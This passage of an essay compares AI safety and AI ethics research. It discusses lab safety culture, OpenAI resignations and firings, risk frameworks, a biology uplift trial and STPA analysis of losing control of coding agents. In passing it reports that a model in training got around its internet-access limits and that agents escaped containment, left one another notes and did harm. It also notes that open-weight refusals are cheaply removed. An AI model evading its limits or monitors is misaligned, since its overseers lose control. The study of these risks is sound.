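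They introduce the process through an imagined computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on online forums and decides to make a career of reducing risks from AI. She gets a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she realises that the people who shaped her career are also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

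Money also brought in people who did not share the ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy a semester free of teaching, without looking into the donor's purposes.

The four sites are good places to see how ideas spread, but less good for finding out how much people disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, based on a standard list of questions, and finds the field more divided than outsiders might infer. Both findings can be right, since people can share journals and funders and still disagree widely, as economists do. But the division counts against the claim that the community is "coherent", at least if that means its members think alike. Ahmed herself has often met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who say they like the community but don't agree with all its ideas.

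### The First Monday issue

The paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Metcalf, of Data & Society, edited the issue with Jenna Burrell, an affiliate of the institute. In their introduction, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications.

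The issue began after a conference rejected a paper of Burrell's and she asked around for other unpublished work about power in AI. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often advised the contributors not to name power, or had found their papers too negative or too general about people. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers.

These rejections are weak evidence of censorship, because a reviewer who calls a paper too general may be right. A group of like-minded authors who review one another's work is also open to the criticism Ahmed makes of AI safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how those researchers built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academia's burdens but perhaps lost them some of its strengths.

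In another paper in the issue, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the leading AI companies to a set of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what these companies do, and that hardly anyone would be talking about AGI now without the ideologies.

### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't show that AI is safe, because a fear can have a social history and still be justified, as the fear of nuclear war was. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Metcalf came close to committing it on the podcast when he described the vision of leaving our biological bodies behind as "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong". He may be right, but a history of who holds the vision and who paid them can't show that he is.

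Ahmed and her co-authors make a more careful claim, that we need to understand the community's culture in order to evaluate what its members say. They have a good case where the main evidence for a claim is that many experts agree on it. If n forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ at 0.2, 100 forecasters are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about 5. It therefore matters a great deal to an estimate of the probability of extinction whether the people polled learned about the subject from the same forum.

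How someone came to a claim matters much less when others can check it. In 2023, Korzekwa warned that a system might do harm while its developers were still testing it. He worked for a group that Ahmed would probably place inside the safety community, but OpenAI's agents did such harm in July 2026.

Ahmed also replies that people should remember AI research could have gone in other directions. Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views of the future such money crowds out. The question is fair even if every fellow's opinions are true, because officials can neglect one real danger while they attend to another. But companies have money too, and historians of beliefs about AI should be as curious about why some executives find the risk so easy to dismiss.

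### From a warning to a decision

This objection doesn't apply to research on how a laboratory works, because the way people handle a warning is one of the causes of an accident. To stop a dangerous run, somebody has to notice the problem, report it, get the report to a person with authority, and persuade that person to act. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of stopping the run is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If staff become afraid to report and that step succeeds only half the time, the chance falls to about 36 per cent, even though the model and the monitoring software are the same.

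David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the drafting of the current version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks. He also oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He then resigned, and on 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

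Robinson objects to what the company calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. Any company that learns by trial and error will make errors, and they become more serious as its models become more capable. If an error could cause an irreversible loss of control, the company can't count on a chance to learn from it. Robinson wants laboratories to run like airports or nuclear power stations, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

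Robinson cites the Hugging Face breach and a later failure that OpenAI reported, in which a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was designed to shut the model down but only alerted staff. He blames such mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. He does not think the problem is unique to OpenAI because, he says, Anthropic once switched off some of its safeguards by mistake.

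OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company had just cancelled the release of a model that often ignored instructions, which gives this reply some support. But holding back a model after building it doesn't provide the layers of protection during training that Robinson is asking for.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* unintentionally reveals a weakness in Robinson's comparison of AI with older industries. Aviation and nuclear power learned about redundancy from disasters that killed thousands of people, and Robinson thinks it is now too dangerous for AI companies to learn that way. They can borrow general principles, such as never relying on a single switch, but nobody has yet written a list of the ways their own systems fail.

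### People who stayed, people who left

Robinson is one witness, and people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff. Those who stay are not a fair sample either, because they have salaries and shares to protect. A useful check is to look for points on which admirers and critics agree.

Calvin French-Owen left OpenAI in the summer of 2025 after a year there. According to Inc. Russia, he liked working there. He said that good ideas could come from anyone and that staff took practical dangers such as misuse and bioweapons seriously. But he also said that the workforce had grown from 1,000 to more than 3,000 in a year, which broke the usual ways of communicating and managing. About eight engineers and four researchers, with a few designers and managers, had built the coding agent Codex in seven weeks. French-Owen admired this speed and Robinson feared it, but both men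 describe it, so we can be more confident that OpenAI worked fast than that either man is right about the company.

Journalists have collected many more accounts. In 2025 a writer for The Atlantic drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. The article described a breach of the protocols of the company's Deployment Safety Board. An April 2026 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

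This reporting is valuable, but a journalist chooses sources for what they know about a story, doesn't ask everyone the same questions and can't share the transcripts with researchers. We learn that a breach of protocol happened, but not how many launches went through the board without a breach.

Anthropic has drawn complaints too. Mrinank Sharma, who led the study of Claude conversations described earlier, left the company in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no examples in that passage, so it is unclear whether he meant a dangerous decision or an ordinary disappointment.

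### Risks that drop off the list

Researchers can also learn something about a company's decisions from its published documents. In the July 2026 paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and innovation, compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published from 2023 to 2026. Some set out the risks a company has chosen to manage, and others exist because a law requires them. Maynard calls the gap between the risks in the two kinds of document the "safety differential".

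Maynard's main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed it, explaining that the framework was for specified severe harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its usage policies, where it had published no thresholds and made no commitments in advance. In May 2026 OpenAI published another framework to meet Californian and European rules, and it again included a similar risk, now called "harmful manipulation". Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime.

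He identifies four filters a risk must pass before a company will put it on its own list: whether it can be measured, how severe it is, whether work on it can be audited, and how much of a competitive disadvantage managing it would create. The severity filter is stricter than California law, which counts 50 deaths or serious injuries as a catastrophe. The persuasion example is also relevant to concerns about harms that accumulate, because a harm spread over millions of conversations will usually fail both the measurement and severity filters.

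Maynard discloses that he wrote his first draft with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares. He then spent three days rewriting it without the model. His comparison relies on dated public documents, so anyone can check it.

The documents show when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and when it came back, but they don't establish why it was removed. OpenAI gave severity as the reason. Its staff might also have found persuasion too hard to measure, or not wanted a launch to depend on it. Robinson, who led the drafting of the framework's current version, might know. Otherwise, a researcher would have needed to attend the meetings to find out.

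### Getting in

Companies have strong reasons to keep a researcher out of those meetings, including trade secrets, security and the fear of embarrassment. From at least 2019, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested shares, often most of what they had earned there. This came out in 2024, after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and of the communications and lobbying departments' growing influence over what they could publish. If he is right, researchers who study only a laboratory's publications see only the work that those departments allowed to be published.

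OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is for staff to judge what they may say. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote on X on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. He lost his job less than three weeks later. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his work, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

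OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their open letter, but they did not say what it was, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, an employee whom an ethnographer asks for an interview now knows that dealings with outside investigators can end in dismissal, but doesn't know which dealings are allowed.

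Researchers can study a laboratory's staff outside the company. The journalist Jasmine Sun goes to the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI circles and interviews people off the record. She told Qureshi, who interviewed her for a podcast, about a man who thought AI systems deserved the future more than humans did. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories. People are unlikely to say such things in a company interview, so her method is good for learning what they believe, but it can't show what they do at work.

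A researcher who gains access to a laboratory will have trouble protecting sources. In a team of five, everyone will recognise the colleague whom a report calls "a senior member of the safety team". Lawyers may also demand field notes as evidence, and a company that California is already suing has reason to fear what the notes contain. Before starting, the researcher would need a written agreement on who owns the notes, what the company may remove before publication and who settles disagreements. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors who will work inside the company. Those contracts could provide a model, although checking safeguards is a different job from studying the people who operate them.

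### Who pays

In September 2026 the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the sociologist James Evans and the political scientist Henry Farrell argued in the New York Times that AI companies are gaining too much influence over social science. Farrell summarises the article in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. The Trump administration has made deep cuts to federal funding for the social and behavioural sciences, while OpenAI and Anthropic are promising very large sums for research on the move to an AI economy. Many social scientists have left universities to work for AI companies.

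Gopnik, Evans and Farrell point out that modern social science arose from the upheavals of the industrial revolution, when people wanted reliable information about how machines were changing society. They think the companies' programmes will serve a narrower purpose, because the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Farrell himself also suspects that some of the money is meant to make an unpopular technology more acceptable to the public.

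This argument is about incentives, and the three don't measure how much the money has changed anyone's findings. It's still a serious worry for research on laboratories, because a company that both pays for a study and controls access to its subject can end the study by withdrawing either one, without asking for a different conclusion. A researcher who hopes to come back next year may also soften the report without being asked. If a foundation or a government agency paid, the company could only refuse access, and people would notice the refusal. The FTX grants to Ahmed's professors are a reason to examine the foundation as well.

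### In the room

Ahmed admires the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied people building AI systems in an earlier period. In Ahmed's words, Forsythe wanted to know what people are doing "when they say they're doing AI". An ethnographer who spent a year with the staff who test a frontier model could ask what they are doing when they say they're doing safety, and would see things that no test of the model would reveal.

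| Event | What an outside evaluator of the model learns | What an observer in the company could record |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software flags an agent | How often the software is right | Who reads the alert, what they think it means and who decides |
| Staff write a safety report for a launch | What the company published | Which findings changed between drafts, and at whose request |
| Managers drop a risk from a framework | That the company no longer reports on it | The reasons they gave one another |
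| An employee objects to a launch | Nothing | Who hears the objection, and how colleagues treat the person afterwards |

The observer could also follow a change as it happens. Years after Challenger was lost, Vaughan had to reconstruct how NASA's engineers had got used to damaged seals. A researcher on site could notice the week people stopped mentioning a kind of alert that used to worry them.

Such a researcher could compare a laboratory before and after a reorganisation. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web, and has since merged safety work with research. The argument for the merger is that safety staff will have a more direct role in decisions about models and launches, though critics can reply that safety staff lose their independence. Someone who had sat in on launch meetings before and after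 the merger could count how often safety objections delayed or altered a launch.

An observer would learn little about the model itself, and people may behave better while she is watching, at least for the first few weeks. She would need to read staff messages as well as listen, since French-Owen says that almost all of OpenAI's internal communication takes place on the messaging service Slack. She would probably not witness a catastrophe or even a serious accident, but in a year she could record how many warnings staff raised, how many reached someone with the power to stop a run, how long that took and how often the run stopped. Those figures are needed to replace the invented nine in ten.

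## Methods the two approaches can share

The observer in the laboratory would need evaluators to tell her which warnings pointed to something dangerous, and the evaluators could learn from her whether anyone acts on their results. Two studies of published research measure how rare such partnerships are, and both find that the two groups work on many of the same problems.

### How far apart the two literatures are

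Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, only 16.9 per cent were linked by a chain of up to five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

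The divide between the fields is real, but Roytburg and Miller overstate how much the connections between them depend on a few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of these connections to 5 per cent of papers. Their results table gives the figure for authors instead, as 88.1 per cent, and shuffling the labels still produces 86.4 per cent. A few prolific authors would therefore account for most of the connections in almost any network of this shape. Roytburg and Miller also classify 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, meaning they had used keywords from both fields.

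In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, which came from their earlier review and from 35 safety laboratories and researchers. A language model gave each paper two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how directly it dealt with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Based on these ratings, they classified 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 brought them together and 32 rejected the other field's framing.

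Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage", and most of these papers probably don't show that. Someone who writes about the internal circuits of a language model has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The researchers' own ratings also weren't fully independent of the model's. The researchers rated 272 of the papers and at first agreed with the model only modestly. They then changed some of their ratings after reading the model's explanations, which raised the agreement.

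AI ethics and AI safety both study at least seven kinds of risk, including unreliable benchmarks, models nobody can explain, weak governance and malicious use. The fields differ more in what they do about these risks. Only ethics papers discuss involving affected people in a system's design, and only safety papers discuss analysing a model's circuits or monitoring its written reasoning.

Among the 163 papers, about three-quarters of those from each field examine what evidence a claim of safety needs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a joint account of what evaluations can establish is the largest opportunity for collaboration. Only six papers examine whether individually safe AI systems are also safe together, although this question became urgent when 1,200 of OpenAI's agents started cooperating.

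### Evaluation in layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to organise such an account. Evaluators examine a risk at three layers: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects wider systems such as an economy. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, each layer calls for a different study.

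| Layer | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model answer expert questions correctly? | Benchmarks |
| Human interaction | Can a beginner do more in a laboratory with its help? | Trials with people |
| Systemic impact | Do more people obtain dangerous pathogens, given the checks that suppliers and police make? | Suppliers' records, incident reports |

Weidinger and colleagues reviewed existing tests and found that most covered only the model's capabilities. They worked at a frontier company, but their finding is what a sociotechnical critic would have predicted.

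Later evaluators have covered some of the layers. NIST's ARIA programme evaluates the model and the people using it but leaves out wider systems. The British institute's count of agents' tools provides some evidence for the systemic layer. Capability scores are also less reliable than they appear. Johnson (2026) reports in *Measuring the Machine* that an early Google model answered a question about family differently when she replaced "not important" with "unimportant". She concludes that evaluators should study a model together with the people and institutions around it, because every test is an intervention.

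Evaluating each layer is expensive, and the systemic layer may produce no data on a catastrophe until one has happened. It's also unclear what to conclude when the layers give conflicting results, as they did for biology in 2025.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The best language models had been outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, which raised the fear that they could turn beginners into competent virologists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters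 switched off.

Nobody taught the participants any biology. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus.

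| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. The people with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

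So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence either way. The completion rates of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent represent four people and five people. If AI help doubled the chance of success, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would miss the difference more than half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 250 people in each group.

To learn more from the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial boost. They also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

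Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a would-be bioterrorist's main difficulties are practical, since the knowledge is already online. Most people in both groups failed, which fits this argument, but the details fit it less well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a hands-on task, because participants could get clear step-by-step instructions. It helped least with cloning, where the obstacle was partly knowledge and the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials.

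Separating the trial's findings about machines from its findings about people helps show which may apply to later models. The wrong sequences are a fault of mid-2025 models that developers may well have reduced since. The participants' clumsiness will last longer, and so may their trouble getting good answers out of a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it lets a beginner watch someone's hands. The upper limit of 2.62, however, applies only to the models Hong and colleagues tested and to people like their participants, so it isn't grounds for reassurance about a model released in 2026 or a trained biologist using one.

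Researchers could still reuse the design after the result is out of date, though. They could keep the tasks and the laboratory, swap in a new model and see how the gap between the groups changes. The internet-only group matters most because it measures what people can already do, so the gap is the marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to report. But a full trial takes a whole summer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a quicker study, in which 57 novices worked on benchmark questions and computer-based tasks. Evaluators could run a similar study on every new model and repeat the laboratory trial when the results rise sharply.

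### Stopping an agent too late

The British institute's Autonomous Systems team uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that could help a company find out whether it might lose control of its own agents. A trial with beginners is little use for this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. The company has the safeguards that real developers describe in public, such as monitoring, human review of code and restricted permissions.

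The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, which in this analysis include the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. She then works back to hazards, which in this method are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One of the eight hazards in this analysis is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Here the safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the engineers and the agent both change the code. The agent is therefore both a controller and under others' control.

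For each order in the diagram, the analyst asks how it could become unsafe: if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when it isn't needed, if it comes too early or too late, or if it ends too soon. For example, an order to shut the agent down comes too late if the safety team gives it after the agent has already done harm.

Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the alert may sit in a queue. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour, so a half-hour delay could be long enough for the harm to occur.

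At OpenAI on 27 June, the alert reached the on-call staff in good time, but they misunderstood what it meant. STPA also covers this kind of mistake, because analysts record what each controller believes about the process and ask how that belief could be wrong. An analyst who had examined the shutdown order in May might have asked what staff would conclude if they saw agents leaving one another notes.

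Carlucci and colleagues also looked for gaps in companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws. They found a named role with the authority to widen a model's deployment, but none with the authority to narrow it or to pause a system, and no named owner for incident reporting. They note that companies may have such people without disclosing it. Robinson's comparison of AI with aviation lacked a list of the ways AI companies' own systems fail, and these findings are a start on one.

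They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how good safeguards wear out. Staff grant exceptions to the rules, delete alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the agents write more code. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the margin of safety. When a new model arrives, the monitors are still set for the old one. Vaughan described a similar process among the engineers who got used to damaged seals.

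FRAM's designers intended it for analysing work as people actually do it, which requires watching them. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled work as companies describe it and could not confirm that any of these patterns occurs. An ethnographer in a laboratory could check whether they do. This is probably the best case for collaboration in the dispute, because the engineers' own method already requires field observation.

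The methods have limits that an ethnographer can't remove. They list hazards without probabilities, so a company can't use them to decide which to fix first. Two analysts may draw different diagrams of the same company, and in this case a language model proposed many of the loss scenarios. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which may be false of an agent that is trying to evade its monitors.

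### Incident reports and imagined disasters

Carlucci and colleagues want companies to report figures that would reveal this kind of decay, including how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to intervene after an alert, and how many permission exceptions exist and how old they are. Companies would publish rough totals and give the details to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. Apart from a two-day pause, OpenAI took more than three weeks to stop the evaluation after the alert of 27 June. A regulator with the same figure from several companies would know whether that was unusual.

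An incident report is useful to both safety and ethics researchers if it records what the agent did and what the staff thought it was doing at the time. Investigators can then judge whether the event was a precursor of a disaster. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that, among papers that try to bridge the two fields, 13 of the 38 safety papers discuss public oversight, a theme that includes auditing and incident reporting, but only one of the 21 ethics papers does. This is odd because accountability is one of the ethics field's main subjects. However, seven of the 26 ethics papers that reject the safety framing do discuss public oversight.

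Incident reports cover only what has happened. To study a disaster that hasn't happened, a team can hold a pre-mortem, the exercise Kroll and colleagues recommended. In 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center held one on a hypothetical terrorist attack that AI had helped bring about, using the casualty and damage thresholds in California's law. One of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explained the findings in the *Harvard Gazette* article "Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?"

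The team expects such an attack to involve a biological, chemical or cyber weapon, and a model that is either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. A company that controls all access to a model can combine refusals, filters and account monitoring, and Casper thinks the combination works very well, though not perfectly. With an open-weight model, anyone can train the refusals away for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says people have already done this to about 15,000 models on Hugging Face. That is a kind of field evidence, since it shows what people do with models after release, which tests of the original models can't.

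Casper also made a forecast that people can soon check. He expects an open-weight model with the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas, because open models have trailed closed ones by about six months.

Most AI plans examine one kind of crisis in depth, but any single scenario tends to favour the remedies its authors know best. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) therefore proposes that planners collect many scenarios and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. If ten out of 15 scenarios required an official with the power to order a data centre to disconnect, for example, a government could create that power without knowing which of the ten would happen. American officials once derived a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, and in 2026 Britain assessed 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies.

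Scenarios can also produce evidence about organisations. A researcher could give the 27 June alert to on-call staff at several companies and record how many would stop the run. The details would have to be disguised, because everyone in the industry knows how the incident ended. Like the Durham comparison, this would show how much depends on the organisation, and it would take days rather than years. But people behave differently in an exercise, when stopping the run has no real consequences for them.

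### Competition for money and attention

Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the objection that work on catastrophe takes attention and money from harms that are happening now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more.

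This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about funders and officials, because money is limited in a way that worry isn't. The participants in the biology trial could have spent a total of almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory, about as many as one ethnographer works in 13 years.

Shared methods reduce this competition, since a hospital could use the same trial design to find out whether AI helps its nurses. But they don't end it, because people who share a method still have to agree on what to count. An incident register that only includes events with at least 50 casualties will miss harm spread over a million conversations. If the register accepts every complaint, the one report of an agent escaping containment may be hard to find.

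### Borrowed words

Another fear is that each side will adopt the other's vocabulary but not its methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "superficial co-optation", using the other community's concerns as rhetorical cover. There are hints of it in their figures. Among papers that deal with both fields, 42 to 50 per cent name discrimination as a risk, compared with 35 per cent of papers that don't. But only 18 to 25 per cent propose ways to make systems fairer, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The researchers warn that none of these differences is statistically significant on its own.

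They also found the phrase "sociotechnical AI safety" unclear, though it had spread after Lazar and Nelson's article and Weidinger's framework in 2023. They left work described this way out of their comparison because they could not tell what the term means in practice or how such work differs from other safety research. Chen and Metcalf, writing from the other approach, had made much the same complaint about "sociotechnical" in 2024.

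Borrowing can also go wrong in the opposite direction. A critic who calls a biased hiring tool a catastrophic risk, without tracing any steps from the tool to a catastrophe, has borrowed the alarming language of catastrophic risk research but not its method. In either case, a reader can ask to see the part of the method that is hard to fake, which here is those steps.

| Claimed method | What to ask for |
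|---|---|
| Layered evaluation | Results from people using the system, with a comparison group |
| Trial with people | The main outcome registered in advance, even if it showed nothing |
| STPA | Who can stop the agent, and how long the alert takes to reach them |
| Pre-mortem | A decision that somebody changed because of it |
| Field study | An observation that surprised the researcher |

Carlucci and colleagues would fail the STPA test because their company is imaginary and they could not name anyone who works there. They acknowledge this and recommend that real developers run the same analysis with the information that outsiders lack.
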